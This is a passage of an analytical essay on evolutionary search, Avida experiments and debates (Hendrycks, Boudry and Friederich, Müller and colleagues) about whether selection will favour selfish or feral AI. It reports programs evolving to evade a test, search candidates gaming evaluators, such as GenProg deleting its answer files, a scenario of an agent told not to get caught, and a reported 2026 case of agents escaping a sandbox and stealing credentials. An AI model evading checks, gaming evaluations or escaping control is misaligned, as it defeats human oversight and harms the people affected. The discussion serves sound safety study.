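Each run started with 3,600 identical programs on a grid with 3,600 places. Each program had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. When a program reproduced, its offspring went at random into the parent's own place or one of the eight places around it and destroyed whatever was there. Random errors caused an average of 0.225 mutations each time a program of the original length was copied. A run lasted long enough for almost 16,000 generations of the original program.

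The researchers offered rewards for nine logic functions, which take one or two strings of 32 bits and output another. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever its two inputs match and a 0 wherever they differ. For the short inputs 0011 and 0101, it outputs 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NANDs, plus instructions that move the data around. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

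Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's processor time, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32. These rewards multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions would get about 33 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none. The system set each program's share relative to the total demand, so a program that gained no new functions got less time as the others improved. Programs thus competed for processor time as well as space.

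The main result came from changing which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genetic variants, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the runs that rewarded everything. They still failed to evolve EQU, because selection did not preserve the simpler functions on which it could build. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a program needs five changes and partial progress brings no reward. Fifty failures make a success rate close to 46% extremely unlikely, but they don't rule out EQU ever evolving this way. Even with a 5% chance of success per run, about one in 13 experiments of 50 runs would produce no successes.

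No particular simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments that left out one or two simpler functions, and each simpler function was absent from the parent of the first EQU program in at least one successful run. The routes to EQU ranged from 51 to 721 steps, counting only those at which an offspring differed from its parent.

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage in full. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Step 110 destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared. A hill-climbing algorithm that accepted only improvements would have rejected the mutation.

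The first EQU program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 particular instructions destroyed the function. But EQU lasted until the end of the run, because programs that lost it could not compete with those that still had it. This is an example of how competition protects an improvement once it exists. The experiment does not show how much competition contributed to the evolution of EQU, because it varied the rewards and kept the competition for space the same.

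Lenski and colleagues also consider the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could build on simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory predicts that complex features will evolve under exactly those conditions. This is a fair reply about biology, but for someone who wants to build AI, the result still depends on rewards for suitable intermediate steps, which people chose in Avida.

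### An instance of evolution or a model of it?

Lenski and colleagues argue that digital organisms undergo the same reproduction, mutation, inheritance and competition that allow organic life to evolve. Ray goes further and says he wants "to synthesize rather than simulate life". Critics might answer that simulated rain does not make anything wet, so simulated evolution need not be evolution.

The comparison with rain works only if evolution requires a particular material. Rain has to be water, but Lewontin's conditions for evolution do not specify a material, or even a mechanism of inheritance. They are more like the rules of chess, and a computer that follows those rules is really playing chess. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* similarly notes that plants and animals evolve under different constraints, but nobody calls plant evolution a simulation of animal evolution.

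Some computer programs only model evolution. For example, a program can use the replicator dynamics to calculate each type's share of a population without containing any individuals that reproduce. Avida, by contrast, contains 3,600 stored programs, and differences between them affect which ones leave copies. An evolutionary search also contains a real population of this kind, even though its candidates are only strings of bits or pieces of code.

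The philosopher Robert Pennock, a co-author of the Avida experiment, defends a similar view in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007). He argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and leaves out another. Which properties are relevant depends on the purpose, so the border between a simulation and an instance can move. In his view, digital systems simulate organic evolution in one sense and are instances of evolution in another. Pennock applies this to evolutionary engineering as well as artificial life, so his argument covers searches whose candidates do not copy themselves.

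His view also explains how Avida can be both a model of evolution and an instance of it. When a biologist uses Avida to study how eyes evolved, it is a model, and its value depends on how well it represents animals. Lenski and colleagues acknowledge that digital organisms differ from organic ones in their genetics, metabolism and environment. The philosopher Philippe Huneman argues that simulations of this general sort can offer only candidate explanations for patterns in nature. This limits what they show about nature, but things may still evolve inside the computer.

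A program does not have to be alive to evolve. According to The New Atlantis, Pennock finds it increasingly hard to doubt that digital organisms are alive, but his argument about evolution does not depend on their being alive.

In a 2009 lecture on machines that surpass human intelligence, David Chalmers suggested that such machines could come from simulated evolution in a virtual environment. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that this confused natural selection with artificial selection, and physical evolution with virtual evolution.

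The contrast between physical and virtual is a weak objection to calling the process evolution. Avida's programs are physical patterns in a computer's memory. They reproduce, even though their environment is virtual, and when one overwrites another, the old pattern is gone.

Pigliucci's complaint is stronger as a claim about what such a process would produce. Natural selection on Earth produced human intelligence, but the 50 Avida populations rewarded only for EQU, the operation that compares two strings of bits, were also evolving, and none of them evolved the ability to perform it. Chalmers's proposal therefore needs a separate argument that the virtual environment would reward intelligence and the steps that lead to it.

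## Selection by a goal that people set

Pigliucci's complaint about artificial selection applies to almost every evolutionary search, because a person decides beforehand what the evaluator will reward. A search with a preset goal can still meet the minimal conditions for evolution, but the goal affects which traits evolve, and researchers disagree about what that means for AI.

### From score to fitness

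The selection rule converts a candidate's score into its fitness, and the same scores can produce very different fitnesses under different rules. Suppose four candidates score 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the search needs four children, each with one parent. The table gives each candidate's expected number of children under three common rules. In a tournament, the search draws two candidates at random, possibly the same one twice, and the higher scorer becomes a parent.

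| Score | Best two have two children each | Chance proportional to score | Tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.13 | 1.75 |

Under the first rule, the best candidate scores twice as high as the next one but is no fitter. If the user added 100 points to every score, the first and last columns would not change, because they depend only on the candidates' order. But in the proportional column, the best candidate's fitness would fall from 2.13 to 1.04 and the worst candidate's would rise from 0.27 to 0.97. Selection would almost disappear, even though the gaps between the scores had not changed.

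Fitness also depends on the rest of the population. The candidate that scores 4 has two children under the first rule, but it would have none if two others scored higher. In a search with elitism, a candidate can remain a parent for many rounds, so its total number of children depends on how soon a better candidate appears.

Scoring candidates does not by itself make evolutionary search a different kind of process from natural selection. Some natural selection involves no assessment. A fast gazelle escapes predators more often and so lives to breed, without anything first measuring its speed and assigning it a number of young. But peahens choose mates partly by their displays, so a peacock's number of offspring depends on another animal's assessment of him. Most biologists now treat such sexual selection as a form of natural selection.

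### Darwin's three kinds of selection

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with domestic animals. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he moved gradually from selection that people plan to selection that nobody plans. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents to produce a particular result, such as a pigeon with a larger crop. In unconscious selection, people breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed, but over centuries their choices can transform it. Darwin's example was a man who gets the best pointers he can and breeds from the best of those. In natural selection, the conditions of life determine which organisms leave offspring.

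Evolutionary search is methodical selection, because the user states the goal before the run starts. The evaluator applies the goal automatically, so the user does not have to look at the candidates.

There is a strong case for treating all three as one process, because Lewontin's conditions require differences in reproduction, whatever their cause. If a farmer slaughters the sheep with thin wool, or a cold winter kills them, the woollier sheep leave more lambs and the lambs inherit thicker wool. The farmer is part of the flock's environment. Boudry and Friederich conclude that human intentions do not affect whether evolution by natural selection takes place.

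Selection by people can still produce very different results from natural selection. Darwin wrote that people select for their own good, and nature only for the good of the organism. Belgian Blue cattle, for example, have so much muscle that most cows need a caesarean section to give birth. A wild population with this trait would quickly die out, but the cattle thrive because farmers value the meat and pay for the surgery. Similarly, a candidate program in an evolutionary search doesn't need to be able to copy or defend itself, because the search loop does the copying and nothing attacks the program.

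### The argument that selection will favour selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies evolutionary theory to the AI industry as a whole. The population is the AI systems that companies and governments develop and use. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

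He supports the first premise with Lewontin's 1970 conditions. AI systems will vary, because different users will give them different goals and limits. Features will persist, because companies will copy and build on successful designs. Some designs will spread and others will disappear.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human control over this process. An organisation that checks every decision will lose business to one that lets its AI act alone, so people will hand over more decisions, eventually including how to develop the next AI. In a scenario he describes as fictional and speculative, one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and rivals will adopt agents like it.

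The second premise comes from biology, where organisms that secure resources for themselves usually leave more descendants. Cooperation can evolve between relatives or between partners who can repay each other, but Hendrycks thinks these mechanisms are unlikely to protect people from far more capable AI. He adds that it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because less altruistic systems would outcompete it.

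Hendrycks thinks such predictions are possible without knowing how future AI will work, and notes that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity. But astronomers had long records of earlier eclipses, whereas nobody has observed advanced AI systems evolving over many generations.

### Domestication as an alternative model

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but their main objection is to the second premise. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds because people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So if "natural selection" includes breeding, it does not reliably produce selfish animals.

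The second premise is more plausible if "natural selection" means only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits. But then the first premise must be that blind selection will dominate AI development, which does not follow from meeting Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of using the broad meaning in the first premise and the narrow one in the second. According to them, Hendrycks justifies ignoring the difference between artificial and natural selection by saying that it matters little in biological theory. They agree that the difference does not affect whether the conditions hold, but they think it is crucial for predicting which traits will evolve.

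Some researchers propose domestication as a better model of AI development. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and people likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. Even when developers use a genetic algorithm, they can change or stop the run.

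Domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that an army could select AI systems for how well they kill, just as some breeders select dogs for aggression. They claim only that the result depends on what the selectors want.

Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" does not support Hendrycks's argument. Boudry and Friederich note that the genes of cocker spaniels have spread by making dogs that people find cute. One could call these genes selfish because they promote their own copying, but this does not make the dogs selfish. The metaphor applies equally to wild and domestic animals, so we cannot use it to predict which AI systems will behave badly.

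Boudry and Friederich are right that the argument depends on a change of meaning, but breeders can also produce selfish behaviour they do not want. When hens share cages, selecting the individuals that lay the most eggs can favour birds that peck and injure their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected groups of hens by how well they did together, and yearly deaths fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations. Breeders had the same control over reproduction in both cases, but measuring success differently led to different behaviour.

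### When the market does the selecting

Hendrycks can answer that no single breeder controls AI. Each company may only want a product that does slightly better than its rivals', and the industry may drift towards selfish AI without anyone choosing it. This resembles Darwin's unconscious selection, in which pointer owners changed the breed by repeatedly making sensible choices for themselves.

Boudry and Friederich agree that markets can produce outcomes nobody intended. Products vary, new products descend from old ones, and customers influence which product lines continue, so markets can meet the minimal conditions for evolution. Markets are not paradigm cases of natural selection, partly because companies borrow so much from each other.

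Competition can also improve safety. Boudry and Friederich cite airlines, which gain customers by being safe and can suffer badly from an accident or attack. Security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly legal settlements for Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar case about nuclear power, where safety standards rose over several decades, although critics had expected the pressure to build cheap reactors to erode them.

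Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two ways in which AI differs from technologies such as nuclear power and aircraft. First, a nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could cause harm in far more ways. Second, engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand the inner workings of AI systems. They reply to the second point that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. This sometimes led to accidents, such as potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but people were still doing the selecting.

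The airline comparison shows that competition can favour safety, but this depends on who is harmed and who notices. Crashes kill an airline's own customers and are hard to hide. An agent that breaks the law without getting caught may benefit its owner while harming people who are not customers and never learn the cause. Customers' choices would then give little protection, and safety would depend more on regulation and legal liability.

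### Breeders, ecosystems and escape

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried than Boudry and Friederich about how long human control will last. Their article *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, defines evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

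They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystems leads to cheating and parasitism even in very simple systems. The parasites in Tierra are an example, and none of the programs there was intelligent.

Boudry and Friederich also think that AI copying itself without human supervision would be dangerous. They compare it to domestic animals going feral, when they escape and breed on their own. The disagreement is mainly about how likely this is. Müller and colleagues give two reasons to expect breeders to lose control.

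The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders have usually chosen traits that do not make animals harder to control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping.

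The other reason is that imperfect control favours whatever can evade it. Suppose one bacterium in a million resists an antibiotic, and the drug kills 99.99% of the others. About 100 ordinary bacteria survive for each resistant one, so the resistant share rises from one in a million to about one in 101. Müller and colleagues expect attempts to control the reproduction of evolvable AI to have a similar effect, so they want this control to be complete.

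An experiment described in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* shows how a test can select for organisms that evade it. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

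Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms evolved that performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so they had a chance of passing the test and then reproducing faster. He finally succeeded by monitoring lineages during the run and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

This result weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They argue that the idea of an AI pretending to be docile during testing assumes the selfish motives it is supposed to explain. Ofria's organisms had no motives, but selection still produced behaviour that looked like deception. However, his organisms copied themselves, so faster copying remained an advantage whenever the test did not detect it. Candidates in an ordinary evolutionary search gain nothing from copying quickly, because the search loop makes the copies.

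In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that AI evolution deserves more attention but argues that we are further from danger than they suggest. He later published a shorter version as a letter in PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral". In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They accept that these abilities did not come from evolution, but think they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

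In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by their appearance and behaviour. This is true, but it does not remove the problem of rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A similar fault missed in one dog would do far less damage than one missed in software that millions of people use.

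Boudry also argues that a language model in use gains nothing from deception, because fooling someone does not help it leave more copies. He therefore thinks that apparent deception by such a model only imitates how people behave. This argument does not cover evolutionary searches whose candidates are AI agents. In such a search, an agent that fooled the evaluator could get a higher score and leave more offspring, which is the kind of feedback Boudry says is missing.

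In a discussion with readers, Boudry cites computer viruses as evidence that self-copying software need not be catastrophic. They have circulated since the 1980s without taking over the internet, because security companies keep improving their defences. But Boudry and Friederich had earlier described most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because they have no source of new variation. Their history is therefore limited evidence about software that could evolve.

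One reader of Boudry's article objected that AI agents had already escaped. According to this reader, a system of agents built on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated computing environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole credentials and kept moving their control system between public services over a weekend, without human help. This was a serious loss of control over what the agents did, but they would also have had to keep copying themselves without supervision to become feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense. For the agents to evolve, the copies would have had to inherit differences that affected how well they spread.

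Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators need a way to measure it. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- it can create new instances of itself;
- changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- it has some means of producing variants;
- rewards, markets or other pressures select among the variants;
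- it has access to outside resources, such as web browsers or cloud computing.

Checking a system against this list is more useful than asking whether it evolves. AlphaEvolve clearly has inherited changes, variation and selection, so it meets the minimal conditions for evolution. But it is a breeder scenario, because its candidate programs do not create new instances of themselves.

### Solutions that nobody wanted

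Controlling reproduction does not guarantee that people get the traits they want, because a candidate can score well without doing what the evaluator's author intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects many examples.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks and gave high scores to those that moved fast. He hoped for creatures that walked or crawled, but some evolved to be tall and rigid and reached high speeds by falling over. Some of these also did a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting the creatures settle on the ground before he started measuring.

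A system called GenProg used evolutionary search to repair faulty programs. One of its tasks was to fix a program for sorting a list of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

Both cases meet the minimal conditions for evolution. The evaluators rewarded something slightly different from what the researchers wanted. The tall creatures had no way to represent the rule they exploited, so the cleverness of these results does not suggest that the candidates wanted to cheat.

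In another GenProg task, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test handled missing files, every candidate then got a perfect score. Selection stopped because the scores no longer distinguished good candidates from bad ones, and the candidate that had deleted the files gained no advantage over the others.

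These cases give Hendrycks some support, because people controlled which candidates reproduced and still got results they did not intend. But the unwanted traits were not selfish, and the researchers could correct the evaluator and run the search again. This would be much harder if the candidates could survive and copy themselves outside the search.

### Searching for novelty

Some searches have no fixed target at all. In novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, a candidate scores well by behaving differently from the others. Its score is its average distance from the most similar behaviours that the search has seen:

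novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Here d₁ to d_k are the distances from the candidate's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.

For example, suppose four robots stop at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10 along a corridor, and k is 1. The first three each have a novelty score of 1, because their nearest neighbour is one step away, and the last scores 8. The search therefore makes children from the robot at position 10. If the children stop at positions 9 and 11, their parent's novelty falls from 8 to 1, although the parent has not changed.

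Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. An ordinary search scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, while novelty search rewarded it for finishing in a new place. In a difficult maze, the ordinary search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39. The ordinary search kept choosing robots that finished in dead ends close to the goal. Novelty search also kept robots that moved away from the goal, so it explored the longer route that reached it.

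Novelty search does not work everywhere. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside, and the search rarely reached the goal.

Selection for novelty still meets the minimal conditions for evolution, because robots inherit their controllers and the more novel robots have more offspring. Evolution does not require the same trait to be useful in every round. In nature, male guppies with rare colour patterns are more likely to survive, so a pattern can lose its advantage by becoming common.

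People have less influence over the result of novelty search than over the result of an ordinary search, but they still have some. Lehman and Stanley chose to compare robots by where they finished. If they had compared the robots by how often they turned, the search would have explored different behaviour.

Novelty search also shows that reproductive autonomy and blind selection need not occur together. Boudry and Friederich treat them together, saying that both make evolution truly Darwinian and that AI evolution in a market would lack them.

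| | People choose what to reward | People set no fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| **The search loop makes the copies** | AlphaEvolve | Novelty search |
| **Programs copy themselves** | Avida with rewards for logic functions | Tierra |

Ofria's experiment suggests that self-copying adds more to the risk of losing control than the lack of a fixed goal does. He enforced a definite goal with a test, but his organisms still evolved ways around the test because copying faster remained an advantage. The robots in novelty search had no fixed goal, but they could not gain that advantage, and they stopped reproducing as soon as Lehman and Stanley ended the run.

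## Trivial and substantive causal roles for selection

A search run can meet the minimal conditions for evolution even if its result isn't due to evolution. For example, with the operator that improved every string, the best string would have reached six ones just as soon without selection. So evolution can be involved in creating an AI system and still explain very little about it.

Evolution's role can be trivial in at least four ways: remote, nominal, formal or redundant. These terms are not standard in biology or philosophy, though other writers have used similar language. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, for example, describes variation, selection and retention as a "nonsubstantive" process that extends even to quantum mechanics.

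### Four trivial roles

Evolution has a remote role in a result when it built something that then produced the result by other means. For example, natural selection built the human brain, and engineers used their brains to write AlphaEvolve. But people also used their brains to design bridges and spreadsheets, so this history cannot explain why an evolutionary search succeeded where another method failed.

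Something that evolved may or may not work by evolution. *Evolution and Natural Selection* describes how the vertebrate immune system makes many different antibodies in a roughly random way. When a cell happens to make an antibody that binds to an invader, that cell multiplies. The immune system thus works by variation and selection as well as being a product of them, whereas a brain that reasons its way to a plan is only a product of them.

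Selection has only a trivial causal role when "evolution" is just another name for trial and error. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner explained learning as a process in which animals try out new behaviours and repeat the ones that have good consequences. Something in the brain registers the good result and generates similar behaviour later, so the successful behaviour does not itself produce the later ones. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes this centralised kind of retention from cases in which successful variants spread by reproducing.

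Many uses of the word "evolution" also leave out the repeated rounds of variation and selection. According to one theory, the developing brain starts with too many connections and keeps the useful ones. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* objects that this is a single round, and so is not evolutionary in the strict sense. Similarly, if a developer tries three settings and keeps the best one, calling this evolution doesn't help explain how the developer found it.

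In a formal role, a process shares selection's equations but has nothing that reproduces. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, point out that Bayesian models and reinforcement learning formally agree with the dynamics of selection. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis A, compared with a rival B, after some evidence:

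new probability of A = pL_A / (pL_A + (1 − p)L_B)

Here p is A's probability before the evidence, and L_A and L_B are the probabilities of that evidence if A is true and if B is true. The rule is the replicator equation with L in place of W, the number of offspring. If A and B start out equally probable and the evidence is twice as likely under A, A's probability rises to two thirds, just as A's share of the population did in the earlier example because A left twice as many offspring. But hypotheses do not have offspring, and the rule cannot add new hypotheses to the initial list.

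Reinforcement learning can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the actions earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. After each choice, the program raises the chosen action's probability by the reward times the gap between that probability and 1. If it chooses the better action, that action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it chooses the other, the better action's probability falls to 0.3. On average, the better action's probability rises to 0.6. This gain of 0.1 equals the action's initial probability (0.5) times its advantage over the average reward (0.2). The frequency of a type with above-average fitness rises in the same way, although here a single program has only adjusted two numbers.

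A dispute about the brain shows how this similarity can mislead. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), the biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that groups of neurons that respond well to a stimulus are strengthened while others weaken. Francis Crick could find no worthwhile analogy with natural selection, but the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy was close. Fernando and colleagues attribute the dispute to two meanings of "selection". George Price wanted a theory that covered any process that picks things according to some property, and he told a friend that his equation applied equally well to choosing radio stations by turning a dial. Edelman's groups fit that theory, but they do not multiply, so they fail the biologist John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution, which has to multiply, pass on its traits and vary.

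Crick also said that changes in the strength of connections could be called "synaptic selection", but that the term would then describe almost all theories of neural networks. By that standard, gradient descent would be selection too, and every language model would be a product of selection. The shared equations are useful because a mathematical result about one process may apply to another, but they do not show that the other process can create new designs as evolution does.

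Selection is redundant if it acts during the run but the variation operator would have found the result without it. The population may still evolve, with parents, offspring and heritable differences. A description of the search loop is not enough to identify a redundant role, because whether selection is needed also depends on the variation operator.

Selection has a substantive role when the ancestors it keeps change which new variants are likely, so that the search reaches a result the variation operator would almost never produce alone. Some philosophers and biologists have doubted that selection can do this.

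### Can selection explain where new things come from?

Hugo de Vries, a botanist who helped found genetics, called natural selection "only a sieve" because it cannot make anything. A change has to exist before selection can favour it, so de Vries concluded that selection plays no part in the individual steps of evolution.

The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a related view in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). He imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does, since each child learned to read before being admitted. Sober argued that selection likewise explains the make-up of a population but not why its individual members have their traits.

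Karen Neander replied in several papers, beginning in 1988, that the classroom is a poor model of cumulative selection. Admitting one child does not affect what the next child has learned, but in evolution the organisms that reproduce in one generation determine where the next mutations can occur. Selection can therefore help explain why a complex trait arose, as well as why it spread.

Godfrey-Smith adapts Neander's terms to separate two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants for granted and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how individuals of a certain kind came to exist at all. He accepts that mutation and recombination are the immediate sources of new variants, but he thinks selection is essential to many origin explanations. In the earlier example of three successive eye designs, selection made the second design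 common and so gave the third more chances to appear.

In support, Godfrey-Smith points out that selection alone produces nothing new and mutation alone has a tiny chance of producing an eye, while the two together can produce one. He does not object to saying that only the combination is creative, but he does object to the claim that mutation explains all origins and selection explains only distributions.

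The argument depends on repeated rounds of variation and selection. The ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined that all sorts of creatures appeared at the beginning of the world and the monsters then died out. Their accounts include variation and selection, but the survivors do not become the starting point for another round of variation. The same is true of best-of-n sampling, so selection there can explain why the user ends up with a good program, but not how the model came to write it.

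Sober and Neander are partly answering different questions. Sober asks why a particular individual has a trait, and Neander asks why the trait appeared in any individual. For evolutionary search, Neander's question is usually the important one. A user wants to know why the run found a fast algorithm at all, and seldom cares why a particular program contains it rather than some other program.

Selection makes a trait more likely to arise only if the trait usually needs many genes, or at least a lot of DNA, a condition Godfrey-Smith credits to the philosopher Patrick Forber. If a single mutation can produce the trait in any type of organism, it does not matter which types selection has made common. Eyes and brains clearly needed many changes. The condition matters a great deal when a language model makes the mutations, because the model can rewrite an entire function in one edit. A result that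 would take random mutation hundreds of steps may take the model only one. As the model improves, fewer results depend on selection.

### Is selection a cause at all?

Some philosophers deny that natural selection causes anything. In *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, Matthen and Ariew (2002) criticise Sober's comparison between evolution and Newton's mechanics. Sober treats selection, mutation, migration and drift as forces that act on a population and combine into a total force. Newton's forces act independently, so physicists can work out the accelerations due to gravity and drag separately and then add them. Matthen and Ariew argue that the factors in evolution cannot be separated in this way.

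Their first example is drift. If someone tosses a fair coin four times, the chance of two heads is 3/8 and the chance of four heads is 1/16. The same coin and way of tossing it explain both results, and no additional force called "chance" acts when all four tosses come up heads. Similarly, trait T might give organisms an advantage over trait T′ in two similar populations, but take over only one of them while T′ takes over the other. Matthen and Ariew say that exactly the same conditions might explain both outcomes.

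Matthen and Ariew reject classifying individual deaths as selection or drift. The death of an animal with poor eyesight that falls off a cliff may look like selection, and the death of a sharp-sighted animal struck by lightning may look like drift. But evolutionary theory describes what affects the probabilities and leaves out the details of single events. They conclude that natural selection is a statistical trend. They compare fitness, as population geneticists calculate it, to the expected return on an investment, which measures growth but does not cause it. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew defended a similar position in "The Trials of Life" (2002).

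Other philosophers consider selection a genuine cause. Roberta Millstein argued in 2006 that it is a causal process in a population, in which physical differences between members lead to differences in reproduction. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that selection passes a common test for causes, because changing it would change how the population evolves. Nobody could change selection without changing some births or deaths, but Shapiro and Sober do not see this as an objection, because selection consists of those births and deaths. Similarly, nobody can raise the temperature of a gas without changing how its molecules move, yet heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure.

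This dispute matters less for evolutionary search than for nature, because the selection rule in a search is code. A programmer can replace it with a random choice of parents and leave everything else unchanged. If the search then succeeds less often over many runs, the rule made a difference. Someone who regards natural selection as a mere trend can still accept this, just as they can accept that a farmer's choice of rams affects the flock.

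Matthen and Ariew's argument does show why it is hard to divide the credit between selection and the model. Suppose a language model alone almost never solves a task, selection alone cannot solve it, and a search that uses both solves it half the time. It would make no sense to say that selection contributed 40% of the success and the model 60%, just as nobody can say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The Price equation divides the change in one round into selection and transmission, but the difficulty remains because selection in that round determines which programs the model edits in the next. A later improvement in the transmission term may therefore depend on earlier selection.

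### The counterfactual test

A practical way to judge selection's role is to compare the search with a version that lacks selection but has the same variation operator and the same number of attempts. If both reach the result about equally often, selection's role was trivial. The number of attempts has to match because more attempts make success more likely even without selection. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grew rapidly in colonial times. The fittest rabbits multiplied, but so did many of the less fit, and a growing population gives new mutations more chances to appear whether or not selection occurs.

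Suppose a program needs change A and then change B, which is useless without A. One search starts every attempt from the original program. The other keeps A when it appears and makes later attempts from the improved version. The table shows each search's chance of finding a program with both changes.

| Chance of each change per attempt | Number of attempts | Always starts from the original | Keeps the first change |
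|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 27% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a weak operator and 1,000 attempts, selection makes a search that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. With 100,000 attempts, or with the stronger operator, selection makes almost no difference to whether the search succeeds, though it may still save time. Whether selection has a substantive role therefore depends on the task, the operator and the budget, as well as on the search loop. A single run cannot show whether selection made the difference, because a search that always starts from the original will occasionally succeed by luck.

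As is well known, the test can miss a cause that has a backup. In a standard philosophical example, two children throw stones at a bottle. The first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it a moment later if the first had missed. Similarly, a search may find its solution among the descendants of program P, but if it had discarded P, the descendants of program Q would have led to an equally good one.

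If selection also preserved Q, removing P alone does not test the role of selection, so the programmer has to turn selection off for the whole run. Alternatively, the operator might have found a solution through independent attempts, without selection. Selection would then have helped cause this particular solution by choosing its ancestors, but the search would have succeeded anyway. We can learn how one program came about by tracing its lineage, but to decide whether evolutionary search is worth using, we need to know how much selection changes the chance of success.

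### A language model that succeeds first time

Suppose a user sets up an evolutionary search, and the language model's first edit solves the task. Selection had no opportunity to affect this solution, because its only parent is the starting program, which the user supplied. The user might still report that evolution found it. If the search continues for another 50 generations without finding anything better, it may produce a large evolving population that contributed nothing to the result.

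Evolution may still have all its trivial roles except the redundant one. Evolution produced the brains of the programmers whose code the model was trained on. The model may have tried and rejected several ideas in its written reasoning before it produced the edit, which some people would call evolution. Its developers may also have trained it by reinforcement learning, whose equations can match those of selection. None of this is a reason to prefer an evolutionary search to asking the model for a solution.

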